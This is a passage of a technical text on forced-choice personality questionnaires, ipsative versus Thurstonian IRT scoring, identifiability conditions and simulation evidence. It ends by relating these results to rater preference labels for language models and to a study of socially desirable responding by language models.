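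Brown and Maydeu-Olivares show this with data from 219 call-centre operators who had earned performance bonuses. They had answered the customer-contact questionnaire in both formats, rating all four statements in each block and then choosing among them. The 16 scales' correlations with the bonus are all positive and add up to 2.41 when the scales are scored from the ratings, but add up to only 0.03 with ipsative scoring. Flexibility, for example, correlates 0.09 with the bonus when scored from the ratings and −0.21 when scored ipsatively. A recruiter who relied on the ipsative correlation might reject flexible applicants because of an artefact of the scoring.

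Ipsative scoring also changes the apparent structure of personality. In a larger sample of 610 people, the researchers looked for a few broad dimensions behind the 16 scales. The ratings produced dimensions such as conscientiousness and agreeableness, whereas the ipsative scores produced contrasts, such as drive versus agreeableness. Conclusions about groups of raters can also depend on the method of analysis. In an example from the reference entry *Ipsative Data* (2022), one analysis separates two raters, who prefer stimuli A and D, from four who prefer B, C and E, while another analysis of the same data leads to a very different conclusion.

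Hontangas notes in *Traditional scores versus IRT estimates on forced-choice tests* that ipsative scores can inform comparisons within a person, for example in counselling, but are not appropriate for comparing people and so for hiring. In 2004, Adam Meade reported that when job applicants answered in both formats, the two led to very different selection decisions. Meade also objected that the traditional scoring has nothing to do with how people choose. It treats a top rank as agreement with a statement, but the rank shows only that the respondent prefers that statement to the others presented with it.

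One old remedy is to measure more traits. If the traits are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, a person's average over $K$ traits has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{K}$, which is 0.58 for three traits and 0.18 for 30. Ipsative scoring removes this average, so it removes rather little when there are 30 traits. But if the traits all correlate 0.2 with each other, the average over 30 traits still has a standard deviation of 0.48, and adding more traits cannot bring it below 0.45.

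### The Thurstonian IRT model

A better remedy is to stop counting points and model the choice itself. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares did so in their 2011 paper. If statement $a$ measures only trait $k$, the utility they assume for respondent $i$ is

$$t_i(a) = \mu_a + \ell_a\theta_{ik} + \varepsilon_i(a).$$

Here $\mu_a$ is the statement's average appeal, $\ell_a$ is its loading and $\theta_{ik}$ is the respondent's trait. The error $\varepsilon_i(a)$, with variance $\psi_a^2$, covers everything else that affects how much the statement appeals to this respondent. The utility therefore includes the noise, unlike the rater's weighted sum. The statement "I keep my paperwork in order" has a positive loading on conscientiousness, and "I struggle to organize my paperwork" has a negative one. The statements in a block are equally keyed if all their loadings have the same sign, and mixed keyed otherwise.

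The respondent prefers $a$ to $b$ if the difference between their utilities is positive. If $b$ measures another trait $m$, the difference is

$$t_i(a) - t_i(b) = (\mu_a - \mu_b) + \ell_a\theta_{ik} - \ell_b\theta_{im} + \varepsilon_i(a) - \varepsilon_i(b).$$

The errors are normal and independent, so their variances add, and the probability of preferring $a$ is

$$P_i(a \text{ over } b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b + \ell_a\theta_{ik} - \ell_b\theta_{im}}{\sqrt{\psi_a^2 + \psi_b^2}}\right).$$

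This is Thurstone's law applied to people who share the same traits. The trait term, $\ell_a\theta_{ik} - \ell_b\theta_{im}$, is the part that depends on the person. If both loadings are 0.8, the statements have the same average appeal and the error variances add up to 1, a respondent who scores 1 on the first trait and 0 on the second has a trait term of 0.8 and prefers $a$ with probability 0.79.

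A block of two statements gives one comparison, a block of three gives three, and a block of four gives six. All comparisons in a block come from a single ranking, so they can't be circular and the model doesn't need Takane's separate error for each comparison. But comparisons that have a statement in common share that statement's error. In a block with statements $a$, $b$ and $c$, the error $\varepsilon_i(a)$ enters the comparisons of $a$ with $b$ and of $a$ with $c$. If something in the wording of $a$ happens to please the respondent, $a$ is more likely to win both. The two error differences have covariance $\psi_a^2$, and their correlation is 0.5 if the error variances are equal. Blocks of two don't have this complication, because each statement is in only one comparison. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares include the shared errors when they estimate the loadings but ignore them when they score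 respondents, a simplification that did little harm in simulations.

### Constraints and small designs

Traits have no natural scale, so the model gives each one a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each block also has its own arbitrary unit. In blocks of three or more statements, the researcher can set this unit by fixing one statement's error variance at 1. In a pair, the two error variances enter the formula only as a sum, which only sets the unit, so the researcher fixes the sum and cannot estimate either variance.

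A questionnaire that measures exactly two traits needs further constraints. Each pair then involves both traits, so the table of pairwise loadings has no zeros to stop a researcher from replacing the traits with mixtures of them. Defining two mixtures of two traits takes four numbers. Requiring both mixtures to have variance 1 determines two of these numbers, and Brown and Maydeu-Olivares determine the other two by fixing both loadings of the first pair. With three or more traits, each pair leaves out at least one trait, and the resulting zeros normally make this step unnecessary.

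Even a design that identifies the model's parameters may provide too little data to test the model. *Fitting a Thurstonian IRT model to forced-choice data using Mplus* (Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, 2012) gives an example with three traits and six pairs. The model has 12 loadings, three correlations between traits and six thresholds, which replace the differences in average appeal. The estimation method fits these 21 parameters to six choice proportions and 15 correlations between comparisons. Since that is also 21 numbers, there are no degrees of freedom left to test the model's fit.

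### The full-rank condition

These constraints settle the units, but they do not ensure that the choices reveal the level of a respondent's traits. Let $L$ be the table of loadings, with a row for each statement and a column for each trait, and let $A$ be the matrix that subtracts one statement from another, with a row for each comparison. The trait terms of all comparisons are then $AL\theta$. For one block of three statements that measure three different traits,

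$$AL = \begin{pmatrix} \ell_1 & -\ell_2 & 0 \\ \ell_1 & 0 & -\ell_3 \\ 0 & \ell_2 & -\ell_3 \end{pmatrix},$$

and further blocks add further rows.

Traits affect the choices only through $AL\theta$, so two respondents with traits $\theta$ and $\theta'$ have the same choice probabilities exactly when $AL(\theta - \theta') = 0$. For different traits always to give different choice probabilities, $AL$ must have full rank, which means that no column is a linear combination of the others. *Item Response Models for Forced-Choice Questionnaires* (Brown, 2016) makes this the central condition. If $AL$ has full rank, the choices identify the means of the traits and their covariance matrix. If it does not, the traits lack an origin, as in ipsative scoring.

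The simplest failure occurs when all loadings are equal. Take loadings of 0.8 throughout, and two respondents with traits (1, 0, −1) and (2, 1, 0):

| Comparison | Trait term | Respondent (1, 0, −1) | Respondent (2, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait 1 with trait 2 | $0.8\theta_1 - 0.8\theta_2$ | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Trait 1 with trait 3 | $0.8\theta_1 - 0.8\theta_3$ | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Trait 2 with trait 3 | $0.8\theta_2 - 0.8\theta_3$ | 0.8 | 0.8 |
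| Trait 1 with trait 2, second statement negatively keyed | $0.8\theta_1 + 0.8\theta_2$ | 0.8 | 2.4 |

The second respondent is one standard deviation higher on every trait, but the first three comparisons can't show this, and adding more blocks of the same kind wouldn't help. The oppositely keyed pair in the last row does separate the two respondents. With the same average appeal and errors as before, the first respondent prefers the positive statement with probability 0.79 and the second with probability 0.99. Because an equally keyed pair measures the difference between two traits and an oppositely keyed pair measures their sum, the two pairs together determine both traits. The third trait then follows from its differences with the other two.

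The matrix can have full rank without mixed keying. A change in a person's traits does not affect their choices if, in every block, it raises the utilities of all statements by the same amount. Brown names two designs that allow this. In one, the loadings are equal within every block, so raising all traits equally has no effect. In the other, they are equal within every trait. For instance, suppose statements about the first trait always have a loading of 1, those about the second 0.5 and those about the third 0.25. Every utility is then exactly 1 higher for a respondent with traits (1, 2, 4) than for one with traits (0, 0, 0), so both choose alike. More generally, the matrix lacks full rank whenever each loading is the product of one number for its block and another for its trait. Brown also gives a design that has full rank with only positive loadings. Its three blocks have the loadings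 1, 1, 1, then 1, 1.2, 0.5, and then 1, 0.7, 2.5.

The rank of the matrix shows whether a person's general level is identifiable, but not how much information the comparisons give about it. If an equally keyed pair has loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, raising both traits by 1 changes the trait term by only 0.1. In a mixed pair with loadings of 0.8 and −0.8, it changes by 1.6. Information grows with the square of this change, so for a respondent who finds the statements in both pairs evenly matched, 256 comparisons of the first kind give as much information about her general level as one of the second kind. All-positive questionnaires can therefore be structurally identifiable but give too little information about general level to be useful in practice.

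### Does IRT scoring remove ipsativity?

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares conclude that the problem of ipsative data "has been effectively solved". Their claim depends on several assumptions. Respondents choose the statement with the larger utility, and a statement's utility rises or falls steadily with the trait. Each statement measures the trait its author intended, with the same loading for everyone. The errors of different statements are independent once the traits are taken into account. The matrix of pairwise loadings has full rank, by a wide enough margin for the available data. If these assumptions hold, the claim is correct, because the model does not force a person's traits to add up to a constant.

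Their evidence comes from the customer-contact questionnaire:

| | Ratings | Ipsative scores | IRT scores from choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of a person's average score | 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Average correlation between scales | 0.22 | −0.07 | 0.12 |
| Sum of the correlations with the bonus | 2.41 | 0.03 | 1.47 |

On all three measures, the IRT scores resemble the ratings much more than the ipsative scores do. IRT scoring also made the broad dimensions behind the scales similar to those in the ratings. However, it barely improved the agreement between the two formats on how respondents rank on individual scales. The median correlation was 0.68 with traditional scoring and 0.70 with IRT scoring. For a recruiter who selects people on one scale at a time, the choice of scoring may matter less than the table suggests.

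Bayesian scoring estimates a person's level by combining the choices with an assumed normal distribution of traits in the population. If all loadings are equal and every pair of traits has the same correlation, the choices contain information only about the differences between a person's traits, and the person's average over all traits is independent of those differences. The most probable average is then zero for everyone, so each respondent's estimated traits sum to zero and the IRT scores are still ipsative.

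If the traits have unequal correlations, a person's average level is related to the differences between her traits, and the scoring predicts her level from those differences. These predictions vary between people even if the choices contain no direct information about level, so the standard deviation of 0.40 in the table doesn't prove that the questionnaire measures level. All 128 statements are positively keyed, and the model was too large for the researchers to compute standard errors or tests of fit, so it is hard to say how much of the spread comes from unequal loadings and how much from prediction. Comparing whole profiles gives more direct evidence. The average distance between a person's profiles in the two formats was 4.02 with traditional scoring and 3.15 with IRT scoring. Part of this reduction may be due to the Bayesian method, which pulls all estimates towards the population mean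 and so towards each other.

Equal loadings also leave the correlations between traits unidentified, as paired comparisons did for the correlations between options. If the loadings are equal within every block, applying the same transformation, which replaces each correlation $\rho$ with $c\rho + 1 - c$, and dividing all loadings by $\sqrt{c}$ leaves every choice probability unchanged. For example, three uncorrelated traits with loadings of 0.8 give the same choice probabilities as three traits that correlate 0.5 and have loadings of 1.13.

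Brown and Maydeu-Olivares warn in their tutorial that this can happen when a questionnaire has only positively keyed statements and either few traits or positively correlated ones. Typical symptoms are loadings close to zero on one trait, large standard errors and implausibly high correlations, and the software may give no warning. They recommend making the loadings in each block equal and setting one correlation to the value that psychological theory predicts. This gives a unique solution, but the other estimated correlations then depend on the theory.

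By contrast, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A Lognormal Ipsative Model for Multidimensional Compositional Items*, don't try to recover a person's overall trait level. They study items in which respondents divide a fixed number of points among several statements. Their model sets all loadings to 1 and requires each person's traits to sum to zero, which makes the scores ipsative by design. They argue that researchers often can't add traits or statements to an existing questionnaire. In 2012, for example, the international school survey PISA used forced-choice items on just three traits to measure students' intentions in mathematics. But they also acknowledge that OPQ32r, a personality test with only positive statements, uses Thurstonian scoring and has assessed millions of candidates a year since 2009. All-positive tests risk having near-equal loadings but don't always have them.

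Mixed keying would avoid the danger, but it conflicts with one of the reasons for forcing a choice, which is to make faking harder. An applicant who has to choose between "I keep my paperwork in order" and an admission of bad temper knows which to mark. Chawota (2026) found in *It's All Relative* that IRT scoring reduced ipsativity but didn't fully remove it unless some blocks contained statements of unequal desirability. More ipsative scores had poorer construct validity, meaning that they measured the intended traits less well, but their averages also shifted less when people faked. The conflict is hard to avoid because a block can reveal a respondent's general level only if it lets her present herself as better or worse overall, and a faker can use the same opportunity.

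### Ideal points instead of loadings

The Thurstonian IRT model assumes that having more of a trait always makes a statement more attractive to a person, or always makes it less attractive. This is wrong for "My attention to detail is about average", which very careful and very careless people both reject. In an ideal-point model, each statement has a location on the trait, and its utility is highest for people at that location. A rater who likes warm answers but dislikes gushing ones would also have an ideal point for warmth.

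The best-known forced-choice model of this kind is the multi-unidimensional pairwise preference model, which Stephen Stark, Oleksandr Chernyshenko and Fritz Drasgow published in 2005. It assumes that the respondent considers the two statements in a pair separately and accepts or rejects each. If she accepts one and rejects the other, the choice is clear. If she accepts or rejects both, she reconsiders until only one is left. With acceptance probabilities $p_a$ and $p_b$, she ends up choosing $a$ with probability

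$$\frac{p_a(1-p_b)}{p_a(1-p_b) + p_b(1-p_a)}.$$

For $p_a = 0.8$ and $p_b = 0.5$ this gives 0.8. Brown shows that if the acceptance probabilities are logistic, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. The decision rule therefore adds little new, and the main difference from the Thurstonian IRT model is how utility depends on the trait.

To compare the two, Brown uses an ideal-point utility in which a statement with location $\delta_a$ loses $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \delta_a)^2$ of its appeal to a person with trait level $\theta$. When two statements measure the same trait, the squares cancel and the trait term is $(\delta_a - \delta_b)\theta$. This is linear in $\theta$, as in the loading model, so choices between these statements can't show which model is true. When the statements measure different traits, the squares remain and can reveal level even without mixed keying. For example, if two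 statements about the first and second traits both have location 1, a respondent with traits (1, 0, −1) has a trait term of 0.5 and leans towards the first statement, while one with traits (2, 1, 0) has a trait term of −0.5 and leans towards the second.

Brown concludes that the rules for fixing the origin are very similar in the two models. The loadings have to vary in one model and the locations in the other. Locations can even be equal within each block if they differ between blocks. For example, both statements could have location 1 in one pair and −1 in another. The trait terms for these two pairs determine $\theta_1 - \theta_2$ and $\theta_1^2 - \theta_2^2$, and dividing the second by the first gives $\theta_1 + \theta_2$. But the division is impossible if the traits are equal. Respondents with traits (0, 0) and (2, 2) both have a trait term of zero in each pair, so these pairs can't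 distinguish them. A pair with locations 1 and −1 would, for much the same reason that a mixed-keyed pair does in the loading model.

In practice, the ideal-point models have relied on extra data. At the time of Brown's review, nobody had estimated the statement parameters of a multidimensional ideal-point model from actual forced choices. Psychologists estimated them from trials in which people judged one statement at a time, then used the forced choices only to score respondents. Nobody had worked out general conditions for identifying the origin when statements also differ in how well they measure their traits.

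### The level of a rater's weights

When raters compare responses, the weight $w_{ik}$ corresponds to the trait and the criterion utility $u_k(a)$ to the loading. Mixed keying also has a counterpart, because a response can be better or worse than its rival on a criterion. Ordinary responses vary so much in their qualities that their utility differences may well have full rank. But the full-rank condition helps psychologists because they know which trait each statement measures, and a developer with only holistic labels has no equivalent knowledge about responses. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares point out that when statements measure several traits, only the differences between loadings can be estimated without additional constraints.

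The level of the weights can be out of reach even when the criterion utilities are known. Imagine that each response is good on one criterion only, with a utility of $g$ there and 0 elsewhere. If $a$ is good on criterion $k$ and $b$ on criterion $m$, then

$$t_i(a) - t_i(b) = g\,(w_{ik} - w_{im}).$$

The choices identify differences between a rater's weights but not their level. A rater with weights 3, 2 and 1 on accuracy, warmth and safety has the same choice probabilities as one with weights 2, 1 and 0, although the second doesn't care about safety. With $g = 1$ and a logistic $F$, both prefer the accurate answer to the warm one with probability 0.73. Comparing the safe answer with a bland one that has a utility of 0 on all three criteria would distinguish the two raters, because the first would prefer the safe answer with probability 0.73 and the second would be equally likely to pick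 either.

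## How well forced-choice models recover traits in practice

A questionnaire whose table of loadings has full rank may still be weakly identified, meaning that the model is formally identifiable but the data barely distinguish some of its parameter values. The trait estimates then depend mainly on the prior (the assumed distribution of traits in the population) and may be close to the population average for everyone.

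Bürkner (2022), in *On the Information Obtainable from Comparative Judgments*, calculated how much a single pair of statements can reveal. Let the statements measure different traits with loadings $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, scaled so that each error variance is $1 - \ell^2$. Describe the respondent by the average $\bar\theta$ of the two traits and the difference $\Delta$ between them. If she could report the exact difference between her two utilities, the pair would give the information

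$$I(\bar\theta) = \frac{(\ell_1 - \ell_2)^2}{2 - \ell_1^2 - \ell_2^2}, \qquad I(\Delta) = \frac{(\ell_1 + \ell_2)^2}{4\,(2 - \ell_1^2 - \ell_2^2)}.$$

Information here is the reciprocal of a variance, so it can be compared directly with the information in the prior:

| | About the average | About the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Equally keyed pair, loadings 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.011 | 0.65 |
| Mixed pair, loadings 0.8 and −0.7 | 2.59 | 0.003 |
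| Prior for two uncorrelated traits | 2 | 0.5 |

One mixed pair provides more information about the respondent's average across the two traits than the prior does, but it takes 174 equally keyed pairs to match the prior. Suppose she is one standard deviation above the mean on both traits and answers 28 equally keyed pairs, with the higher loading on one trait in half of them and on the other trait in the rest. Her expected score for the average is 0.14 instead of 1. Actual choices provide even less information, because a choice records only which utility is larger and keeps at most 64 per cent of the information in the difference between the utilities. Testing more people doesn't help much, because it makes the estimates of the loadings more precise but adds no choices by this respondent.

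Bürkner also proves that, when a design treats all traits alike, the best test has as many mixed pairs as equally keyed ones. In an example with five traits, 20 pairs and no loading above 0.8, the best mixed design gives a standard error of about 0.37 per trait, compared with about 0.73 for the best equally keyed design.

### Simulations with three to five traits

In a simulation, researchers know the true traits and can check the scores against them. Bürkner, Schulte and Holling (2019), in *On the Statistical and Practical Limitations of Thurstonian IRT Models*, generated answers from 2,000 artificial respondents per trial, all to blocks of three statements. They varied the number of traits from three to five, the number of blocks per trait from 9 to 27, the correlations between traits, and the size and sign of the loadings. This made 180 conditions, and they ran 100 trials of each with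 the program Mplus. They defined reliability as the squared correlation between estimated and true traits. The results for independent traits and high loadings, between 0.65 and 0.95 in absolute size, include these:

| Traits | Blocks per trait | Keying | Reliability | Bias in trait correlations | Trials that converged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | equal | 0.59 | −0.44 | 84% |
| 3 | 9 | mixed | 0.88 | 0.01 | 98% |
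| 3 | 27 | equal | 0.69 | −0.38 | 94% |
| 3 | 27 | mixed | 0.95 | 0.00 | 61% |
| 5 | 27 | equal | 0.82 | −0.19 | 94% |
| 5 | 27 | mixed | 0.96 | 0.00 | 30% |

For three traits, nine mixed blocks per trait gave better scores than 27 equally keyed ones.

A simple benchmark helps to interpret the reliabilities. Imagine a score that captures the differences between a person's $K$ traits perfectly and their overall level not at all. If every two traits correlate $\rho$, its reliability is

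$$(1-\rho)\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right),$$

which is 0.67 for three independent traits and 0.80 for five. The long equally keyed tests, with 0.69 and 0.82, did hardly better. The biases point the same way. Fully ipsative scores of independent traits have an average correlation of −0.5 for three traits and −0.25 for five, and the simulated scores came about three quarters of the way to these values. They were not completely ipsative, though. When three traits all correlated 0.3, the reliability of the long equally keyed test was 0.60, clearly above the benchmark of 0.47, so the unequal loadings did supply some information about level.

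Mplus often failed to converge and returned no scores on the longest tests with mixed keying, typically because it had estimated a negative variance. These tests otherwise gave the most accurate scores. The Bayesian program Stan fit the same model without this problem, which suggests that the failures came from the estimation method and not from a lack of information. Mplus nearly always converged on the long equally keyed tests, even though their scores were less accurate, so convergence is weak evidence of accuracy.

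Agreement between programs doesn't show that their estimates are accurate either. Bürkner and colleagues fitted single datasets with Mplus, Stan and lavaan. For three independent traits and 27 equally keyed blocks, the programs' estimates of the same trait correlated 0.96 to 0.99 with one another but only 0.78 to 0.85 with the true values. All three programs also estimated correlations of −0.26 to −0.59 between the traits, when the true correlations were zero. The programs use the same model and similar assumptions about the population, so they make similar errors where the choices contain little information. With mixed keying, their estimates correlated 0.96 to 0.98 with the true values.

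### Mixed keying and faking

These figures for mixed keying assume honest respondents, but job applicants can usually tell which statement of a mixed pair to mark. Bürkner and colleagues therefore argue that test developers can't both match the statements in a block for desirability and key them in opposite directions.

Mixed pairs also lose information when people fake. Suppose the wish to impress adds the same amount to the utility of the desirable statement for every applicant. If 98 per cent then choose that statement, each choice carries about a fifth of the information of a choice between evenly matched statements. If 99.9 per cent choose it, each choice carries about 2 per cent. The reliability of 0.95 is therefore an upper limit, and a test used for hiring may fall far below it. Test writers also often produce negatively keyed statements by adding a "not", which makes comparisons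 harder. Even without this complication, only 76 per cent of the participants in a think-aloud study by Sass and colleagues said they had no difficulty keeping three statements in mind.

Relabelling the traits doesn't avoid the conflict. If a psychologist scores emotional stability instead of neuroticism, every equally keyed pair of neuroticism with another trait becomes a mixed pair, and vice versa. But the statements and their desirability stay the same. The conflict depends on whether a questionnaire compares desirable statements with undesirable ones, whatever the signs in the table of loadings.

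In the simulations in Bäckström and Björklund (2023), *Why Forced-Choice and Likert Items Provide the Same Information on Personality*, forced choice with many items and mixed keying recovers the same information about traits as ordinary ratings, including the tendency to give socially desirable answers. Bäckström and Björklund therefore recommend wording statements neutrally, which works in either format, instead of relying on forced choice.

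Xiao, Liu and Li (2017), in *Integration of the Forced-Choice Questionnaire and the Likert Scale*, tested a mixed format in which respondents rate a few statements individually and choose between the rest. Each rating gives direct information about the level of one trait. In simulations with two or five traits, a small number of ratings improved the results, especially in short tests where forced choice alone did badly. In tests with two traits, the ratings also removed the need to fix two loadings, whose true values researchers don't know in practice. But ratings bring back leniency and faking, so Xiao and colleagues advise using few of them and choosing statements with low social desirability.

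Raters who compare two answers from a language model seldom have a reason to fake, but lopsided pairs cause a similar loss of information. When one answer is both more accurate and warmer than the other, a rater's choice can reveal the level of their weights, much as a mixed pair reveals the level of traits. If nearly everyone picks the better answer, though, the labels reveal little about how much any one rater cares about accuracy or warmth.

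### Do thirty traits solve the problem?

Measuring many traits seems to help, since the benchmark rises with $K$. Bürkner and colleagues tested this in 2019 by simulating 1,000 people who answered 90 blocks on 30 traits, again with loadings between 0.65 and 0.95. They ran one trial per condition in Stan, because the other programs needed more memory than their computers had. With equal keying, reliability was 0.87 for independent traits and 0.91 for traits correlated as in an earlier version of the personality test OPQ32r. With mixed keying, it was 0.90 and 0.92. They concluded that equally keyed questionnaires with 30 traits give accurate and non-ipsative scores.

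A year later, the same researchers reached a less favourable conclusion in *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?* (Schulte, Holling and Bürkner, 2020). They examined 384 conditions with 5 to 30 traits and found that scores from equally keyed items stay partly ipsative even with 30 traits. Two differences between the studies explain most of the disagreement.

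How well the models recover traits depends partly on the size of the loadings. Schulte and colleagues analysed the German version of the NEO-PI-R, a widely used personality questionnaire with 30 scales, and found that its loadings average 0.5. When they gave the simulated statements similar loadings, reliability stayed below 0.80. Under the most favourable realistic conditions with equal keying, the typical error was 0.46 standard deviations. The 95 per cent interval for an average person therefore runs from −0.90 to 0.90, a range that contains 63 per cent of the population. With the high loadings used in 2019, reliability again reached 0.8 once a test measured ten or more traits. But statements with such high loadings have to be very similar to each other, which suits a narrow trait better than a broad one such as agreeableness.

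The other difference is the test for ipsativity. In 2019 the evidence came from the reliabilities and the correlations between traits, neither of which is sensitive to level when there are 30 traits. The trait correlations from the equally keyed test had an average bias of −0.03, exactly what fully ipsative scores of 30 independent traits would show. A score without any information about level could still have a reliability of up to 0.97. Level mattered more in only one condition, where all 30 traits correlated 0.3. That maximum then falls to 0.68, and the reliability was only 0.70 with equal keying, compared with 0.91 with mixed keying. Bürkner and colleagues set this result aside because they thought it unrealistic for 30 traits all to be positively correlated.

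To test how well the scoring recovers a person's overall level, Schulte and colleagues correlated the average of each person's estimated traits with the average of the true ones. With equal keying and independent traits, the correlation was low and did not improve as the number of traits grew. With equal keying and realistic correlations between traits, it improved as traits were added but never exceeded 0.85, even with high loadings and 30 traits. Mixed keying gave higher values. They conclude that most of the information about level came from the correlations between traits and much less from differences between loadings. This means the scoring mostly predicts a person's level from the shape of her profile.

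Predicting a trait from the others can work quite well. Bürkner found that, in the NEO-PI-R, the other traits explain on average 23 per cent of the variance of each of the five broad traits, and 81 per cent of the variance of each of the 30 narrow ones. But the prediction depends on assuming the right correlations. In his calculations, a prior that wrongly treated the traits as independent reduced reliability considerably for ten or more traits, especially when loadings were low. The prediction is also least useful for people with unusual trait levels. When few traits were measured with similar loadings, the errors were largest for people who were high or low on everything, who are often the applicants an employer most wants to identify.

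Part of the benefit of more traits comes from having a longer test. Both simulation studies measured each trait in nine blocks in these comparisons, so a questionnaire on 30 traits had 90 blocks and one on five traits had 15. When Bürkner held the total number of pairs constant, equally keyed tests with small loading differences did best with around ten traits, because more traits left too few statements for each.

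Graded answers, which let respondents say how strongly they prefer one statement, help more. Five answer categories retain about 65 per cent of the information in the exact utility difference and ten retain about 85 per cent, whereas a plain choice retains about 13 per cent under the conditions Bürkner considers realistic. He estimates that an equally keyed test with 90 pairs, five answer categories and ten traits can reach a reliability of 0.8 if some of the traits are negatively correlated, the loadings average 0.8, and the loadings in each pair differ by 0.2. These requirements are demanding, and the calculation treats the loadings and trait correlations as known. Finer categories also do not correct the imbalance between information about level and information about differences, because even the exact utility difference contains little information about level if the loadings are similar.

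### Evidence from real respondents

Nobody knows the true traits of real people, so psychologists compare forced-choice scores with other measures. Schulte and colleagues review this research and find no clear advantage for the Thurstonian model. In three studies, its scores correlated on average 0.76, 0.79 and 0.62 with ratings on corresponding scales. Even with such substantial correlations, the two formats can rank many individuals differently.

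Comparisons of Thurstonian scoring with the traditional count of points have also given mixed results. In one study, Thurstonian scores correlated more consistently with outside criteria. Two others found very similar results for both methods, and another found that Thurstonian scores didn't separate different traits well. Fisher and colleagues scored the same questionnaire both ways and found an average correlation with job performance of 0.38 for the traditional scores and 0.00 for the Thurstonian ones. This shows that a more realistic model of choice doesn't guarantee more useful scores, though a single result doesn't show that the older method is better.

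Compared with rating scales, forced choice had equal or slightly lower validity in three studies and predicted school grades slightly better in one. Most of these studies are unfair to forced choice, because the outside measures were often rating scales themselves and the participants had little reason to fake, so the format's main advantage, resistance to faking, could not appear. One exception used colleagues' feedback on managers, which raters have some motive to distort. Forced choice did better there, but the criterion was also a forced-choice measure, and ratings did equally well once the researchers added a bias factor to the model. Partial ipsativity complicates all these comparisons because it shifts the sum of the traits' correlations with any criterion towards zero.

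Weak identification can turn up in ordinary test development. Tsaousis and Al-Owidha (2024), in *Development of a Forced-Choice Personality Inventory via Thurstonian Item Response Theory (TIRT)*, arranged 75 statements about five traits into 25 blocks of similar desirability and analysed the answers of 823 university students. To make the model converge, they had to fix the correlations between the traits at values from an earlier study in the same cultural context. The model's fit was good on one index (RMSEA = 0.045), but on another (CFI = 0.869) it was below the 0.90 they cite as reasonable.

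The analysis doesn't fully support Tsaousis and Al-Owidha's view that the inventory is an adequate measure of personality, though they recommend further work on its reliability and validity. The correlations are an input, so the students' choices can't confirm them. An acceptable fit also doesn't show that the scores capture level. To test that, the researchers would need a measure of level from outside the forced choices.

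### Questionnaires for language models

Researchers also give personality questionnaires to language models to describe how the models tend to respond. Like job applicants, the models often shift towards socially desirable answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) tested whether forced choice reduces this shift. The study used nine models released in 2025 by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and 50 fictional personas written with known values on the five broad traits. Each model answered as each persona twice, once instructed to be honest and once instructed to make the best possible impression.

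The questionnaire had 60 statements. In one format, the model rated each statement on a seven-point scale. In the other, it compared the statements in 30 pairs, on a seven-point scale from "left much more accurate" to "right much more accurate". Two of the models had rated each statement's desirability from 1 to 9, and in a test on 100 adjectives such ratings correlated 0.95 with human ones. An optimisation program then paired statements whose desirability ratings differed by at most 0.18 points, such as "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure".

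Nine models and five traits gave 45 possible shifts between the honest and the flattering answers. All 45 were statistically significant and in the desirable direction in the ratings, but only four were significant in the graded comparisons. The comparisons also preserved much of the personas' profiles, with honest scores correlating at least 0.50 with the intended traits for most models. The ratings often did better, partly because they supplied 60 answers instead of 30.

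Okada and colleagues conclude that matched comparisons greatly reduce desirable responding, but the small effects in the comparisons could also mean that the models faked as much as before in a direction the pairs hardly measure. All 30 pairs are equally keyed if neuroticism is scored as emotional stability, as one would expect after matching for desirability. Mixed-keyed pairs ought to give good information about level, but the 12 pairs conventionally labelled as mixed keyed all involve neuroticism, the one trait on which low values are desirable. The questionnaire is therefore least sensitive when a model shifts towards the desirable end of all five traits at once, and the ratings show this kind of shift.

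Okada and colleagues fitted one model to the answers of all nine language models under both instructions, with the same loadings throughout. Their prior for each set of answers treated the traits as independent standard normal variables, and they did not estimate correlations between traits. Yet they had drawn the personas from a distribution with correlated traits, for instance 0.43 between agreeableness and conscientiousness. The prior also has the same mean for honest and flattering answers, so where the pairs contain little information about a trait's level, it pulls both estimates towards that mean and makes the shift look smaller.

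The recovery of the personas can't rule this out either. Given the trait correlations used to generate the personas, scores that captured all the differences between the five traits but nothing about their overall level would still correlate about 0.74 with each intended trait. Schulte and colleagues used a more direct check, which here would mean comparing each persona's average score, with neuroticism reversed, to the average of its intended traits.

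## Why hidden criteria can be recombined without changing any choice

Unlike the psychologist, a developer who collects holistic labels has no list of which items measure what, and collecting more of the same labels doesn't make up for the missing list. To separate this problem from a shortage of data, consider the best case for holistic labels, in which the developer records who gave each label, every rater labels a great many pairs, and the weighted-sum model of overall utility is correct.

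Put the overall utilities in a table $T$, with a row for each rater and a column for each response. Let $W$ be the table of weights, with a row for each rater and a column for each criterion, and let $U$ be the table of criterion utilities, with a row for each criterion and a column for each response. The model is then $T = WU$. Now take any $K \times K$ matrix $R$ that has an inverse. Since

$$WU = (WR^{-1})(RU),$$

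the criteria in $RU$ and the weights in $WR^{-1}$ produce exactly the same overall utilities. Each new criterion is a combination of the old ones, the new weights undo the combination, and every choice probability stays the same. The usual name for such a change is a rotation, although $R$ may also stretch or skew the criteria.

Suppose Anna cares only about accuracy and Ben cares equally about accuracy and warmth. The table describes them and the two answers about rice in terms of accuracy and warmth, and then in terms of "accuracy plus warmth" and "accuracy minus warmth":

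| | Accuracy | Warmth | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt answer | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Friendly answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Anna's weights | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ben's weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Whether the criteria are accuracy and warmth or their sum and difference, Anna's totals are 3 for the curt answer and 1 for the friendly one, so with a logistic $F$ she picks the curt answer with probability 0.88. Ben's totals are 1.5 and 1.5, so he is equally likely to pick either. The two pairs of criteria also give the same totals for every other answer, because half the sum plus half the difference always equals the accuracy. But switching from accuracy and warmth to the sum and the difference takes Anna from one concern to two and Ben from two to one, so their choices can't show which of them has only one concern.

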